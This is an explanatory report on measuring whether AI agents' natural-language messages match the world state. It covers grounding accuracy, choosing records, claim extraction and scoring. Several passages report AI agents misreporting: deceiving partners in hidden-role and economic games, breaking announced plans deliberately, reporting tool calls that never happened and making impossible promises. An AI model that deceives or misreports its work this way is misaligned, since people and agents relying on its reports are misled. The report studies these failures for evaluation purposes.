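# Measuring whether agents' natural-language messages match the state they describe

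## What it means for a message to match the state it describes

Robots and software agents that share a task increasingly coordinate by writing to each other in ordinary language. One agent may report where it saw an object or that it has finished a step, and the agents that read the report plan around it. An evaluator measures whether such messages match the state they describe by comparing them with a record of the actual state at the time, or of what the agent had seen, and counting how much agrees. The practical worry is that errors spread. *PCM* (2026), which proposes attaching cryptographic evidence to agents' messages, notes that once a receiver accepts a false claim, it becomes a premise for every agent downstream. It adds that language models sometimes report results of tool calls that never happened.

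An agent is a system that perceives an environment and acts in it on its own. The environment can be a house, a simulated warehouse or a shop's order database. The world state is the environment's actual condition at a given time, and in a test the simulator, database or log stores it. Agents rarely see all of it. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard description, in which each observation shows the agent part of the world state. From these observations the agent builds a belief state, its own picture of the environment, which may be wrong. Partial observation also makes messages useful, because one agent can report what another has not seen.

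Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, illustrate the distinction with two simulated household robots that start in different rooms. For each robot, they keep one set of the things it has directly observed so far and a larger set that adds whatever its partner has mentioned. The items found only in the larger set are hearsay. Tracking them separately matters because hearsay can persist after its source is gone. In the experiments of *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), honest agents could go on relaying false evidence after the deceiving agent had left the group. An agent's observation record is everything it had perceived up to the moment it sent a message. If that record includes messages from others, it should mark them as messages, because reading "the door is locked" is different from having tried the door.

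A message is natural-language text that one agent sends to another agent or to a person. A claim is a single statement, taken from a message, that can be true or false by itself.

### Two keys in a house

In an invented example, two robots, A and B, are looking for keys in a house. A sees a red key in the kitchen and leaves. B then moves the key to the study without A seeing. A, which has never entered the bedroom, writes to B: "The red key is in the kitchen and the blue key is in the bedroom." The blue key is indeed in the bedroom.

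A's observation record supports the claim about the red key, but the claim is now false. The claim about the blue key is true, although A had no basis for it. The false claim matters more to someone about to fetch the keys, because the red key is no longer in the kitchen, but the unsupported claim is probably the greater concern for someone deciding whether to rely on A in the future.

Write Ω(x) for everything the two robots have observed between them when the house is in state x. Let x′ be a state that differs only in where the blue key lies, and suppose neither robot has looked anywhere that would reveal the difference, so that Ω(x) = Ω(x′). *Global Coherence* (2026) proves that agents following a deterministic procedure will then exchange exactly the same messages in both houses. An opening message depends only on what its sender observed, and each later message depends only on what its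 sender observed and the messages before it, so the whole exchange depends only on the joint observations. A would therefore still have written "bedroom" if the blue key had been in the bathroom. More rounds of discussion would not help, and neither would longer or better-argued messages, because one of the robots has to go and look. A might choose "bedroom" as a sensible default because people do keep keys in bedrooms, and over many houses that default could be right fairly often, but it would still carry no information about this house.

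### Four questions about one message

Evaluations often conflate four things that are distinct in the example: whether the message is true, whether the sender had evidence for it, whether it gives the receiver any information, and whether the receiver acts on it.

The philosopher Paul Grice separated most of these for human conversation in *Logic and Conversation* (1975), which lists maxims that cooperative speakers can expect each other to follow. Three of them are relevant here: do not say what you believe to be false, do not say what you lack adequate evidence for, and be as informative as the exchange requires. The first two fall under a more general maxim, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* entry gives as "Try to make your contribution one that is true". A broke the evidence maxim with its claim about the blue key. Its claim about the red key was also false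 but broke none of the maxims, because A had seen the key and had no reason to doubt what it had seen. A false claim therefore does not prove deception, or even carelessness.

Grice noted that the maxims can also conflict. A speaker may be unable to say as much as the listener needs without going beyond the evidence. Any score for truth needs to be paired with a score for informativeness, because an agent that only ever writes "the keys are somewhere in the house" will score perfectly on truth and evidence but be useless.

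How informative a message is depends on what the reader already knows. B moved the red key, so A's claim about it gives B no usable location, though it does reveal that A's information is out of date, which B may want to correct. The claim about the blue key is new to B only if B has not already been in the bedroom. Grice's maxims apply to the speaker, but a receiver can ignore even a perfectly informative message, as Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) point out in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*. B, for example, might carry on searching room by room.

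### Why task success cannot stand in for the measurement

Whether the robots complete their task doesn't show whether their messages were accurate. Suppose they have to bring both keys to the front door. B collects the red key from the study, where B had left it, then goes to the bedroom because A said the blue key was there, and finds it. The task succeeds even though A was wrong about the red key and only guessing about the blue one. The task could also fail after an accurate message, if A reported both locations correctly but B lost a key on the way.

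In *A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating*, Bezerra and Yamazaki (2026) argue that when a system pools reports from robots and sensors, a score on its final answer cannot show whether it reasoned correctly or reached the answer by accident, for example by relying on the wrong evidence or attaching its prediction to the wrong object. They built 350 scenarios in which evidence arrives piece by piece, and compared each system's belief with a reference after every piece. Accuracy rose and fell as evidence arrived, and the final score did not reflect large failures in the middle. The benchmark tests beliefs rather than messages, but an agent that reported its belief halfway through would include those errors in its message.

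Outcome measures can be misleading when the object of study is the messages themselves. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür tested two household robots running on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without communication, the robots duplicated effort by choosing the same action on the same target in 94% of their joint decisions. When they could send messages, each of which used one planning step, that rate fell to under 2%, but the share of tasks they completed also fell, from 71% to 53%. Neither figure explains the other. The explanation came from comparing the messages with what each robot had seen, so anyone looking only at conflicts and completed tasks would have missed it. Of 511 mentions of objects and places, 337 referred to things that neither robot had observed, and only 59 to things the sender had seen and the receiver had not. Some of the 337 may be predictions rather than inventions, because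 the category includes both. The model is also several generations old, so these rates should not be applied to current systems. Newer models show the same gap between success and accuracy. *QUACK* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) audited a hidden-role game in which the strongest crew won 81.1% of its games but got 16.4% of its checkable claims about places and sightings wrong.

### From invented codes to fluent English

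Researchers first encountered this problem with agents that did not use human language. The philosopher David Lewis had described a signaling game in which a speaker describes an object and a listener has to pick it out from several. In *Emergent Language*, a survey of 181 publications, Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024) credit that game with shaping computer science research on agents that develop their own languages. Early studies used hand-built simulations. Between 2016 and 2018 the work surged as researchers turned to reinforcement learning, which trains agents by rewarding success. The agents began with meaningless symbols and, if training succeeded, developed a code that let them complete their task.

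High task success can reveal almost nothing about what agents' messages describe. In one game that Lazaridou and Baroni describe, the sender sees two photographs, one marked as the target, and transmits a single symbol. The receiver sees the same photographs and has to point to the target. Trained agents became good at this. In 2018, Bouchacourt and Baroni took agents trained on photographs and tested them on blobs of random noise, and the agents did nearly as well as before. The symbols were evidently not names for kinds of things, such as "dog" or "car", and probably encoded some shallow visual comparison between the two images.

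*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) explains that today's agents run on language models that can produce new text in response to ordinary language, and that they use software tools to perceive the world and act on it. The words in their messages already have meanings people know, so nobody has to decode "the blue key is in the bedroom", and anyone with access to the bedroom can check it. (Further training for task reward can pull the wording away from ordinary usage again, which researchers call language drift.) But fluency doesn't make the sentence depend on what is actually in the bedroom. A fluent guess reads exactly like a report, so it is less likely than an opaque code to seem in need of investigation.

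### Two senses of "grounding", and a working definition

The connection between language and the world is usually called grounding. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) distinguishes five senses of the word that researchers often conflate. Two of them matter for agents' messages.

Referential grounding connects words to the things they stand for. Stevan Harnad's classic 1990 statement of the difficulty describes someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language with only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads the learner to more symbols, never to the things they stand for.

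Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, use "grounding" for the process by which the participants in a conversation come to believe, mutually, that they have understood each other well enough for current purposes. In one of their transcripts, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", and he says "yeah" before she answers "no". The grounding is the repair in the middle, and it does not depend on whether her answer is true.

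Two agents can successfully ground a falsehood in Clark and Brennan's sense. If B asks about a key, "the red one, in the kitchen?", and A answers "yes", each has understood the other even if the key is in the study. Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021), in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*, observe that language-technology researchers use "grounding" for any linking of text to data or images, and they urge the field towards the richer, conversational sense. They have a good case for dialogue design, and *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) builds on that sense. But checking messages against a state requires a link between words and the world. An evaluator can read A's answer as any English speaker would and look in the kitchen. This requires less than Harnad asked for, because the evaluator doesn't have to settle whether the words mean anything to A.

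The term "grounding accuracy" does not refer to a single agreed metric. In research on agents that operate computer screens, it is the established term for the share of predicted points that land inside the correct screen element, and *DRS-GUI* (2026) uses it this way. Bezerra and Yamazaki score grounding by whether an output refers to the required physical object. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) measures "grounding awareness" in personal assistants, which is closer to Clark and Brennan's sense of grounding. Numbers from these works are not comparable.

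The working definition is this: grounding accuracy is the share of checkable claims that match the record chosen for the check. As a fraction,

grounding accuracy against record R = (claims that match R) ÷ (claims that R can settle).

A claim is unverifiable if the record can neither confirm nor contradict it, and unverifiable claims are left out of the score. Against the world state at the moment of sending, both of A's claims can be checked and only the blue key's location matches, so the score is 1/2. Against A's own observation record, the red key's location matches, but the blue key claim is unverifiable because the record contains nothing about the bedroom, so the score is 1/1. An evaluator who thinks A should not have made the blue key claim without evidence can count it in the denominator as unsupported. The score is then 1/2 again, but the claim counted as correct is now the one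 about the red key. A grounding accuracy figure therefore means little unless the evaluator specifies both the record and which claims the denominator includes.

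## Choosing the record to check a message against

An evaluator can check A's message about the two keys against any of three records: the world state, A's observation record, or what A believed when it wrote the message. A's belief matters most if the evaluator suspects A of lying, but the evaluator has to infer it because no simulator stores it.

### True or false, supported or unsupported

A claim can be true without support and supported without being true, which gives four combinations.

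| | A's observation record supports the claim | A's observation record does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "The red key is in the kitchen", sent before B moved it | "The blue key is in the bedroom" |
| **False** | "The red key is in the kitchen", sent after B moved it | "The blue key is in the bathroom", a wrong guess |

A check against the world state penalises false claims, whether or not the agent's observations supported them. If the evaluator counts unsupported claims as errors instead of dropping them as unverifiable, a check against the observation record penalises claims the agent had no evidence for, even if they are true. An agent that guesses well will therefore score better against the world state than against the observation record.

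Checking messages against the sender's belief sorts them differently from the table. Suppose B has moved the red key to the study, but A still thinks it is in the kitchen. A wants the key for itself, so it writes that the key is in the study. The claim is true even though A is lying.

Published labels do not always make the choice of record obvious. *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (2025), a benchmark on deception in group games, counts a statement as true if it was correct when the speaker learned it, even if the game has changed since. Under its rules, A's claim about the red key would be true, and the claim about the blue key would be neutral because A doesn't have the information to settle it. Checked against a simulator's log, the first claim is false and the second is true. The meaning of "unsupported" also varies. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025) uses it for a belief that the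 reference record neither confirms nor contradicts, which is closer to what this report calls "unverifiable".

### Lies and honest mistakes

If A itself had carried the red key to the study and then written that it was in the kitchen, the message would contain the same words and fail the same check against the world state. The observation record distinguishes the two cases because it includes the move only in the second.

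A's observation record doesn't settle what A believed. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) illustrates this with a football referee. In one version, a linesman makes an error and the referee, who has no way of knowing, repeats it. In another, the referee has all the relevant information but is paranoid and sincerely believes in a bribe that never happened. Both referees are honest but wrong. A message that contradicts its sender's observation record may therefore come from a lie or from a failure of memory or reasoning.

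An agent's role and incentives provide some further evidence. Yuan and colleagues audited a hidden-role game, counting a crew member's false claim about a place or sighting as hallucination and an impostor's false claim as deception. Across all games, 15.1% of the crew's checkable claims about places and sightings were false, as were 22.1% of the impostors' checkable claims of all kinds. The two rates cover different mixtures of claims, so the difference between them is not meaningful. But crew members made false claims even though they have little reason to lie about where they have been, so some of the impostors' "deception" is presumably ordinary error too.

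A message can also be checked against the sender's own report. In *WOLF* (2025), which uses the party game Werewolf, each speaker privately labels its own statement as deceptive or not and gives its confidence in that label. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) scored honesty separately from the accuracy of a model's beliefs. Among the models tested, larger ones had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest, a difference that a single truth score would have hidden.

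Self-reports are weak evidence by themselves, because a model that misleads its partner may also mislabel its statement. *Did you lie?* (2026) considers three kinds of evidence for a model's beliefs, namely its behaviour, its internal workings, and the fact that someone deliberately instilled the belief, and treats none of them as sufficient alone. It also warns that the check can alter the belief, for example if the evaluator starts the model's answer with part of the content. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that developers can condition a model to produce false statements that have little to do with what it believes. Without good evidence of belief, an evaluator should report that a claim was false and contradicted the sender's record, but should not call it a lie.

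### When the claim has to be true

Every claim about the environment also refers to a time, usually through its tense. Suppose A sees the red key in the kitchen at tick 10 of the simulation, B moves it at tick 18, and A writes at tick 25. "The red key is in the kitchen" is false, while "the red key was in the kitchen when I left" is true. "The red key was in the kitchen just now" is false if "just now" covers the last five ticks and true if it covers the last ten. "Just now" has no correct length, so the evaluator has to choose one before scoring and publish it with the results.

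Duration claims need a stricter test, because "I was in the hall the whole time" is true only if A was there at every tick of the period. Yuan and colleagues convert each time reference into a window of ticks and label a duration claim a "near miss" if it holds for only part of its window. This separate verdict distinguishes an agent who stepped out briefly from one who was never there.

A message can also go out of date before the receiver reads it. If A had written at tick 15 and B had read the message at tick 30, the claim about the red key would have been true when sent and false when read. An evaluator can score the message against the state at sending to assess the sender, or against the state at reading to find out what the receiver could safely act on.

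It can matter a lot whether a message is checked against the current state or the state when it was written. In *When Memory Lies*, Sun and Zhang (2026) gave language models a written memory of an 8 × 8 grid of ice, with one claim per cell, such as "Frozen ice, safe to walk". Every claim was true when the memory was created. The experimenters then turned some safe cells into deadly holes and some holes into ice. They called an entry stale if it was now wrong about whether its cell was dangerous. In their main experiment, about 14% of entries were stale, so the memory was still roughly 86% accurate. GPT-4o, now an old model, died in 28.0% of episodes with no memory and in 74.4% with the unfiltered memory, even though it could also see the current grid. Removing the entries that the model itself judged stale reduced deaths to 31.6%. The average accuracy of 86% was a poor guide to this risk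 because a few wrong entries lay on the agent's intended path.

Agents also rely on each other's outdated messages. In one *AgentsNet* (2025) example, two Gemini 2.5 Pro agents stopped writing to each other because each assumed the other was no longer available, and both based their final answers on outdated information.

Whether a record supports a claim can change over time, as can whether the claim is true. If A saw the red key in the kitchen and later passed B in the hallway carrying a red key, A's record as a whole no longer supports "the red key is in the kitchen", though one observation in it still does. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios built around this kind of indirect conflict. In one, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg but never says they have stopped cycling. The best model tested answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. A language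 model asked to judge whether a record still supports a claim is therefore likely to miss some of these conflicts.

### Plans and promises

"I will search the bathroom next" states a plan, so the evaluator has to compare it with what A does afterwards, not with the current state of the house. "Next" sets a clear deadline. "I'll search the bathroom" doesn't, so the end of the episode is a reasonable default. The evaluator also needs a rule for plans that A drops for a good reason, such as a message from B that the bathroom is empty. Plan statements are best scored separately from grounding accuracy, but any factual claims inside them can still count towards it. For example, "I'll search the bathroom because I've finished the hall" includes a claim about the hall.

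An agent that breaks its announcement may have lied or may have changed its mind. To tell these apart, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) logs three stages as groups of five agents play economic games: a private plan, a public announcement and a final action. If the plan differed from the announcement and the agent acted on the plan, the break was premeditated. If the plan matched the announcement and only the action differed, the agent changed its mind after speaking.

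GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in a game about splitting a restaurant bill, and almost all of those breaks were already in its private plans. When the same model played a game in which one player must volunteer to take a loss for the group, only 4.5% of its breaks appeared in its plans beforehand. The agents see everyone's announcements before they act, so many of these breaks may be reactions to what others said. The plans are also text written by the model, and they may not reflect what drove its choice. A broken announcement doesn't have to harm anyone. In the restaurant game, agents running on Llama-4-Maverick kept announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, which left the whole group better off than if everyone had ordered the expensive one.

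An evaluator can check some promises as soon as an agent makes them. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies agents that promise things their deployment rules out, such as following up after they have shut down. To check these promises, the evaluator needs a record of what the agent can do and when it will shut down.

### Certainty words

"The blue key is probably in the bedroom" is harder to score than the same claim without "probably", because finding the key in the bathroom doesn't refute it. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem in training pairs of small language models to play text adventure games. One model writes short claims about the game world and labels the certainty of each on a seven-step scale from "confirmed" to "unknown". The other chooses actions based on those claims, the goal and the latest observation, without seeing the full history, so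 the claims work much like messages between two agents. They may describe only the state of the game, not plans.

A judge, which is another language model, compares each claim with the true state of the game. It marks the claim correct if the fact is true and the label suitable, partially correct if the fact is true but the label is badly off, incorrect if the fact is false, and unverifiable if the state cannot settle it. Then

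score = (correct + ½ × partially correct) ÷ (correct + partially correct + incorrect).

If A had labelled both claims "confirmed", the claim about the red key would score 0 and the claim about the blue key would score 1/2, for an overall score of 1/4. Labelling the blue key claim "possible" instead would raise the overall score to 1/2.

Under this rule, a false claim earns nothing whatever its label, so a wrong "possibly in the bathroom" scores no better than a wrong "certainly in the bathroom". This is a drawback for anyone who wants to encourage honest hedging. The judge also sees the true state but not what the agent had observed, so it can penalise "unknown" for a fact the agent had no chance to learn. Grading certainty properly requires both the world state and the observation record. Singh and colleagues partly make up for this with another training reward, which compares each update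 with the latest observation and counts the new facts missed and the outdated claims left in place.

The Brier score handles hedges better. It converts each label to a probability and averages the squared distance from the outcome, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better, and a false claim scores 1 if labelled "confirmed" (probability 1) but only 0.25 if labelled "possible" (probability 0.5). Over 14 steps of play, the average fell from 0.40 to 0.28. The paper describes the scores as staying below 0.25, the result of answering "possible" every time, but both of these averages are above that.

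Part of the error comes from converting "unknown" to a probability of about zero. That treats the claim as almost certainly false, when the label means only that the agent has no evidence. Claims labeled "unknown" were true 68% of the time in early steps and 54% later. The "confirmed" label was reliable, with at least 95% of those claims true.

With the larger of the two base models, the system completed 79.3% of tasks on average, against 74.0% for the strongest trained alternative. Cutting the seven labels to two lowered the system's average to 65.3%. Removing the two rewards that depended on the judge lowered it only to 75.3%, and success on cooking tasks rose from 69% to 82%. These results support graded certainty more strongly than they support training on the judge's verdicts.

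### Checking claims while the robot works

*GAMMA* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) checks claims before anything acts on them. Its simulated robot must remember events it can no longer see, such as which container hides a cube after a shuffle. A writer model views the camera images and adds short lines to a shared text memory. A reasoner model reads the memory but not the images, and issues the robot's next instruction. Between the two, a program compares each claim with the output of an object detector and chooses one of four responses.

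The program admits a claim once there is evidence for it and defers it until then. In one episode, the writer reported that the robot had pressed a button while the detector still registered the button, so the program held the report back and admitted it one step later. The program can also correct wrong coordinates, for instance by substituting the position of the nearest suitable object. It rejects duplicates and claims of a kind that a purpose-built program measures more reliably. These checks mostly test whether what the camera shows supports a claim. Likewise, in training, every coordinate in an example has to appear in the writer's inputs, so that the writer never learns to state positions it could not know.

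With these checks, the robot succeeded in 66.0% of episodes across sixteen tasks, compared with 51.2% without them. Success rates for much smaller models rose more, from 32.3% to 57.4%. Deferral mattered most where the robot had to press buttons. Without it, success on one such task fell from 84% to 57%, because the writer reported each press at the time presses usually finish rather than when that press had finished.

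Removing rejection lowered the average the most, to 55.1%, but nearly all of that loss came from three tasks in which a special program replaces the writer's claims. On one of them, the model could not tell clockwise from counterclockwise movement better than chance. Much of the overall gain therefore came from better measurement, and the special programs depend on regularities in the benchmark that may not hold in a new environment.

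### What to log, and what to do without a full log

An evaluator can choose only among the records that were kept. Most of the checks above need data that is easy to save during a run but hard to recover later.

| What to log | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Every change in the world state, with its time | Checking truth at sending and at reading, "just now" and duration claims |
| Every observation each agent receives, with its time | Separating supported claims from guesses, and some lies from mistakes |
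| Each message as sent and as delivered, with sender, receiver and both times | Finding stale or damaged messages |
| Each agent's actions | Checking plans and reports of finished work |
| Private plans and stated beliefs, where agents produce them | Separating planned deception from a change of mind |
| What each agent can do and when it will stop running | Finding promises that were impossible from the start |

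Both the sent and the delivered versions of a message matter because the text can change in transit. An evaluator who has only the delivered version may blame the sender for an omission that happened on the way. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged messages between agents and logged each original alongside what arrived. When they removed part of a message's content, 76.2% of the resulting task failures gave no immediate sign of trouble, compared with 10.0% when they replayed an outdated message.

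The log should also include changes made by the test environment. The game that Yuan and colleagues built moves the surviving players to random rooms after each meeting, and its log records the move. Without that entry, a truthful account of a player's route would look impossible. Designing the test with the records in mind also helps. *When Truth Is Distributed* builds each scenario from a sequence of states, a set of observations for each role and the messages between roles. It ensures that the agents' combined information determines the state, so missing information cannot explain a wrong answer from the group.

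Outside a simulator, a complete log is often unavailable. The evaluator can use other independent evidence, such as camera footage, software tool outputs or database entries, and mark claims that this evidence can't settle as unverifiable. If there is a camera in the kitchen but not in the bedroom, the evaluator can check only A's claim about the red key, and should report that the score covers one of two claims. If A and B say the blue key was in different rooms at the same moment, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody can establish which.

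Evaluators should not fill gaps in a log with guesses. Zhou and colleagues, for example, excluded runs without complete detection records from their count of silent failures. The remaining claims may still be unrepresentative, because cameras and databases tend to cover the places and events that someone already thought worth recording, and agents may be more accurate about those than about the rest.

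## Splitting messages into claims and scoring each one

One message can mix true and false statements, as A's first message to B did. A single verdict on the whole message would hide this, so evaluators usually split messages into claims and check each one separately.

### The procedure

Suppose A writes to B again at tick 40: "The red key was in the kitchen when I left. I've been in the hall since then, and neither key is in the bathroom. Somebody must have dropped the blue key before we arrived." The evaluator has chosen to check against the world state. In the simulator's log, the red key is in the kitchen until B moves it to the study at tick 18. A leaves the kitchen at tick 12 and stays in the hall except for ticks 34 to 36, when it looks in the bathroom. The log starts when the robots enter the house. The evaluator then works through six steps:

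1. Extract the claims. A's message contains five, because "neither key is in the bathroom" makes a claim about each key.
2. Give each claim a subject, a place and a time. "I" becomes A, and "since then" becomes "since A left the kitchen".
3. Convert the time into a window of ticks.
4. Look up the subject in the log for that window.
5. Assign a verdict.
6. Add up the verdicts, and state which claims the denominator includes.

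| Claim | Window | What the log contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The red key was in the kitchen when A left | Tick 12 | Red key in the kitchen | True |
| A has been in the hall since leaving the kitchen | Ticks 13–40 | A in the hall for 25 of 28 ticks | Near miss |
| The red key is not in the bathroom | Tick 40 | Red key in the study | True |
| The blue key is not in the bathroom | Tick 40 | Blue key in the bedroom | True |
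| Somebody dropped the blue key before the robots arrived | Before the log starts | Nothing | Unverifiable |

Three of the four checkable claims are true, so A's grounding accuracy is 75%, and one claim in five is unverifiable.

The first two steps usually need a language model, because people and agents can phrase the same claim in many ways. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), the extractor picks out a sentence that contains something verifiable, rewrites it so that it makes sense alone, identifies the relationships it expresses, and then splits it. The rewriting matters for agents' messages, which are full of sentences like "it isn't there any more" that can't be checked until the object and the place are named. A second prompt tells the checking model to compare the extracted claims with the original sentence without using outside knowledge.

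A program can check a claim against the records when the claim is exact. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a system that uses programs for exact claims and a language model for claims that need interpretation. Sauron grades whether an AI assistant's work met a list of requirements, and it accepts evidence only as a claim with a type and a pointer to a specific place in the records. To check the claim that a savings goal is $20,000, a program compares the figure with the stored value. A language model judges claims such as whether a report attributes overspending to one-off purchases, and it sees only the claim and the cited passage so that earlier reasoning cannot affect its judgment. Sauron rejects claims whose source it cannot retrieve, and records the evidence behind every verdict.

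The test covered 2,586 requirements that people had already graded. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, Sauron scored 0.96 on F1, which combines the share of failures a verifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A verifier that read only the assistant's final response scored 0.65. The two systems differ in other ways too, but most of the gap probably comes from having records to check, because a third verifier that could inspect the final state but not the history of actions scored 0.92.

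### QUACK: checking claims in a hidden-role game

Yuan and colleagues apply the whole procedure in QUACK, the hidden-role game whose results appeared earlier. Six agents move around a ten-room map. Five are crew members with tasks in particular rooms, and the sixth is an impostor who can kill crew members in the same room. When an agent reports a body or calls an emergency meeting, the survivors speak in turn and then vote on whom to eject. The crew wins by ejecting the impostor, finishing its tasks or lasting until time runs out. The impostor wins when only one crew member is left.

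Each agent sees a map of the rooms that doesn't show the other players, an image of its own surroundings, and a short text summary. It knows where it went and whom it met, but has to rely on other agents' messages for the rest. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, all vision-language models, played the game. Each model played the crew against every model as impostor, including itself. This made nine pairings of 30 games each, or 270 games in total.

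GPT-5.5 turns each statement made in a meeting into structured claims of five types:

- A location claim places a player in a room, or gives the rooms a player passed through in order.
- A sighting claim is that the speaker saw another player in a room.
- An activity claim is that a player was doing a task, travelling or waiting in a room.
- An accusation names a suspected impostor.
- A defence vouches for another player.

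A program then reconstructs which room every player occupied at every tick, including rooms they only passed through, and applies a fixed rule to each type of claim. For example, a route must match the order of rooms in the log, and a sighting requires that the two players could see each other. The same list of claims therefore always gets the same verdicts. A person who checked 200 of the results disagreed with only one, though the rates change considerably when a different model extracts the claims.

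The program gives each claim one of five verdicts: true, false, wrong room, near miss or unverifiable. For example, one crew member's claim to have seen a player called Diana alive in the security room at ticks 2 and 3 is false, because Diana was already dead. "Wrong room" means the activity happened, but not in the room given in the claim. "Near miss" is for duration claims that are only partly true.

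Some settings need a further verdict for claims that the evidence can't settle yet. In GAMMA, the robot system described earlier, Liu and colleagues re-check a deferred claim at every tick until it gets a final verdict or the episode ends. An evaluator needs a rule for scoring claims still pending when the episode ends.

### What the QUACK rates measure

A claim is checkable in QUACK if it has any verdict except "unverifiable". The main rates over all 270 games are these:

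| Rate | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crew truthfulness | Crew claims found true ÷ all checkable crew claims | 76.8% |
| Spatial hallucination | Crew location and sighting claims found false or in the wrong room ÷ checkable crew location and sighting claims | 15.1% |
| Impostor truthfulness | Impostor claims found true ÷ all checkable impostor claims | 62.6% |
| Deception rate | Impostor claims found false ÷ all checkable impostor claims | 22.1% |
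| Deception sophistication | Impostor near misses ÷ impostor near misses and false claims together | 1.3% |

Crew truthfulness and spatial hallucination add up to 91.9% rather than 100% for two reasons. Truthfulness covers claims about activities as well as locations and sightings, while spatial hallucination covers only locations and sightings. A near miss also lowers truthfulness without counting as a hallucination. For example, if a crew makes ten checkable spatial claims (eight true, one false and one near miss) and ten checkable activity claims (seven true), its truthfulness is 15/20, or 75%, and its spatial hallucination rate is 1/10, or 10%.

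The way Yuan and colleagues average the rates probably contributes too. They calculate each rate for each game and then take the mean over games, and they may have counted games in which the impostor made no checkable claim as zeros. When Claude Opus 4.7 played both sides, the impostor's truthfulness was 38.8% and its deception rate 11.2%. Those two rates share a denominator, and its deception sophistication was zero, meaning no near misses, so by the definitions the remaining 50% of its checkable claims would all have to be "wrong room". Zeros in the average are a likelier explanation, because the two rates added up to exactly 100% when the same model played impostor against a GPT-5.5 crew. If the crew's rates were averaged the same way, 76.8% is too low as an estimate of how often crew claims were true, and 15.1% is too low as an estimate of how often spatial claims were wrong.

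The GPT-5.5 crews mentioned earlier won the most games (81.1%), and 16.4% of their checkable spatial claims were wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 crews had the lowest error rate, 11.5%, and won 74.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro crews had the highest error rate, 17.3%, and won 71.1%. These results show that the error rates could not have been inferred from the win rates, but they do not establish that accurate crews win less often, because the confidence intervals for the three win rates overlap. Removing the images from the all-GPT-5.5 games, so that agents had only the text summary, raised spatial hallucination from 12.4% to 17.4%, yet the crew won one more game out of 30 than before.

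QUACK scores accusations differently because one such as "I suspect Bob" can be right by luck. It records whether the target was the impostor and, separately, what evidence the accuser had. Across all games, 45.0% of accusations rested on something the accuser had directly observed, 43.4% on other players' testimony, and 11.5% were strictly unsupported, meaning the accuser had neither kind of evidence.

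The middle category makes a large difference. An earlier version of the paper checked only whether the accuser could have observed evidence itself, and reported that 53.5% of accusations were unsupported. That check groups accusations based on hearsay with ones the agent made up. An agent that accuses Bob because two others said they saw him near the body has a reason, though relying on hearsay may be unwise when one of the players is lying. The three-way split is better because it separates these cases, and it is possible only because the log includes every message and every observation.

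Only 1.3% of the impostors' false claims were near misses, so the impostors rarely made small changes to a true account of where they had been. The crew ejected the impostor after 75.2% of the meetings in which it had made a false claim. By contrast, *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that deceptive agents in 1,100 simulated games of Among Us mostly equivocated and seldom stated falsehoods. QUACK would probably miss this equivocation because its extractor is instructed to leave out vague and unverifiable claims.

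That instruction causes another problem besides missing evasive answers. Claims the extractor discards are left out of every total, so the "unverifiable" verdict applies only to claims that looked checkable at first, and nobody can work out what share of everything the agents said could be checked. It would be better to extract vague claims, label them and exclude them at the scoring stage.

### Choosing a denominator

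Suppose a longer test of the two robots produces 50 messages, and the extractor finds 120 claims in them. The log has enough information to check 90 of these claims, of which 72 are true and 18 are false. The false claims are spread over 12 messages, and another 10 messages contain nothing checkable.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True claims, out of checkable claims | 72 ÷ 90 | 80% |
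| True claims, out of all claims | 72 ÷ 120 | 60% |
| False claims, out of all claims | 18 ÷ 120 | 15% |
| Unverifiable claims, out of all claims | 30 ÷ 120 | 25% |
| Messages with no false claim, out of all messages | 38 ÷ 50 | 76% |
| Messages with no false claim, out of messages with something checkable | 28 ÷ 40 | 70% |

Depending on how good they want the robots to look, an evaluator can report accuracy as 80%, counting only checkable claims, or as 60%, counting all claims but only crediting those confirmed true. The second figure is the first multiplied by the share of claims that are checkable: 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. Neither is a good estimate of how many of the 120 claims are actually true. That share could be anywhere from 60%, if every unverifiable claim is false, to 85% (102/120), if every one is true, and the log can't narrow the range.

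When few claims are unverifiable, excluding them changes the supported share only slightly. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) classified 85,022 claims from groups of agents answering factual questions, 77,293 as supported, 5,540 as hallucinated and 2,189 as unverifiable. Supported claims make up 90.9% of the total, or 93.3% if the unverifiable ones are excluded. Because the paper reports all three counts, readers can calculate whichever share they need.

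The share of all claims that are false, used in the third row, can fall even if the robots correct no false claims. If they added 60 unverifiable remarks to their messages, this rate would fall from 15% to 10%, while the rate among checkable claims would stay the same.

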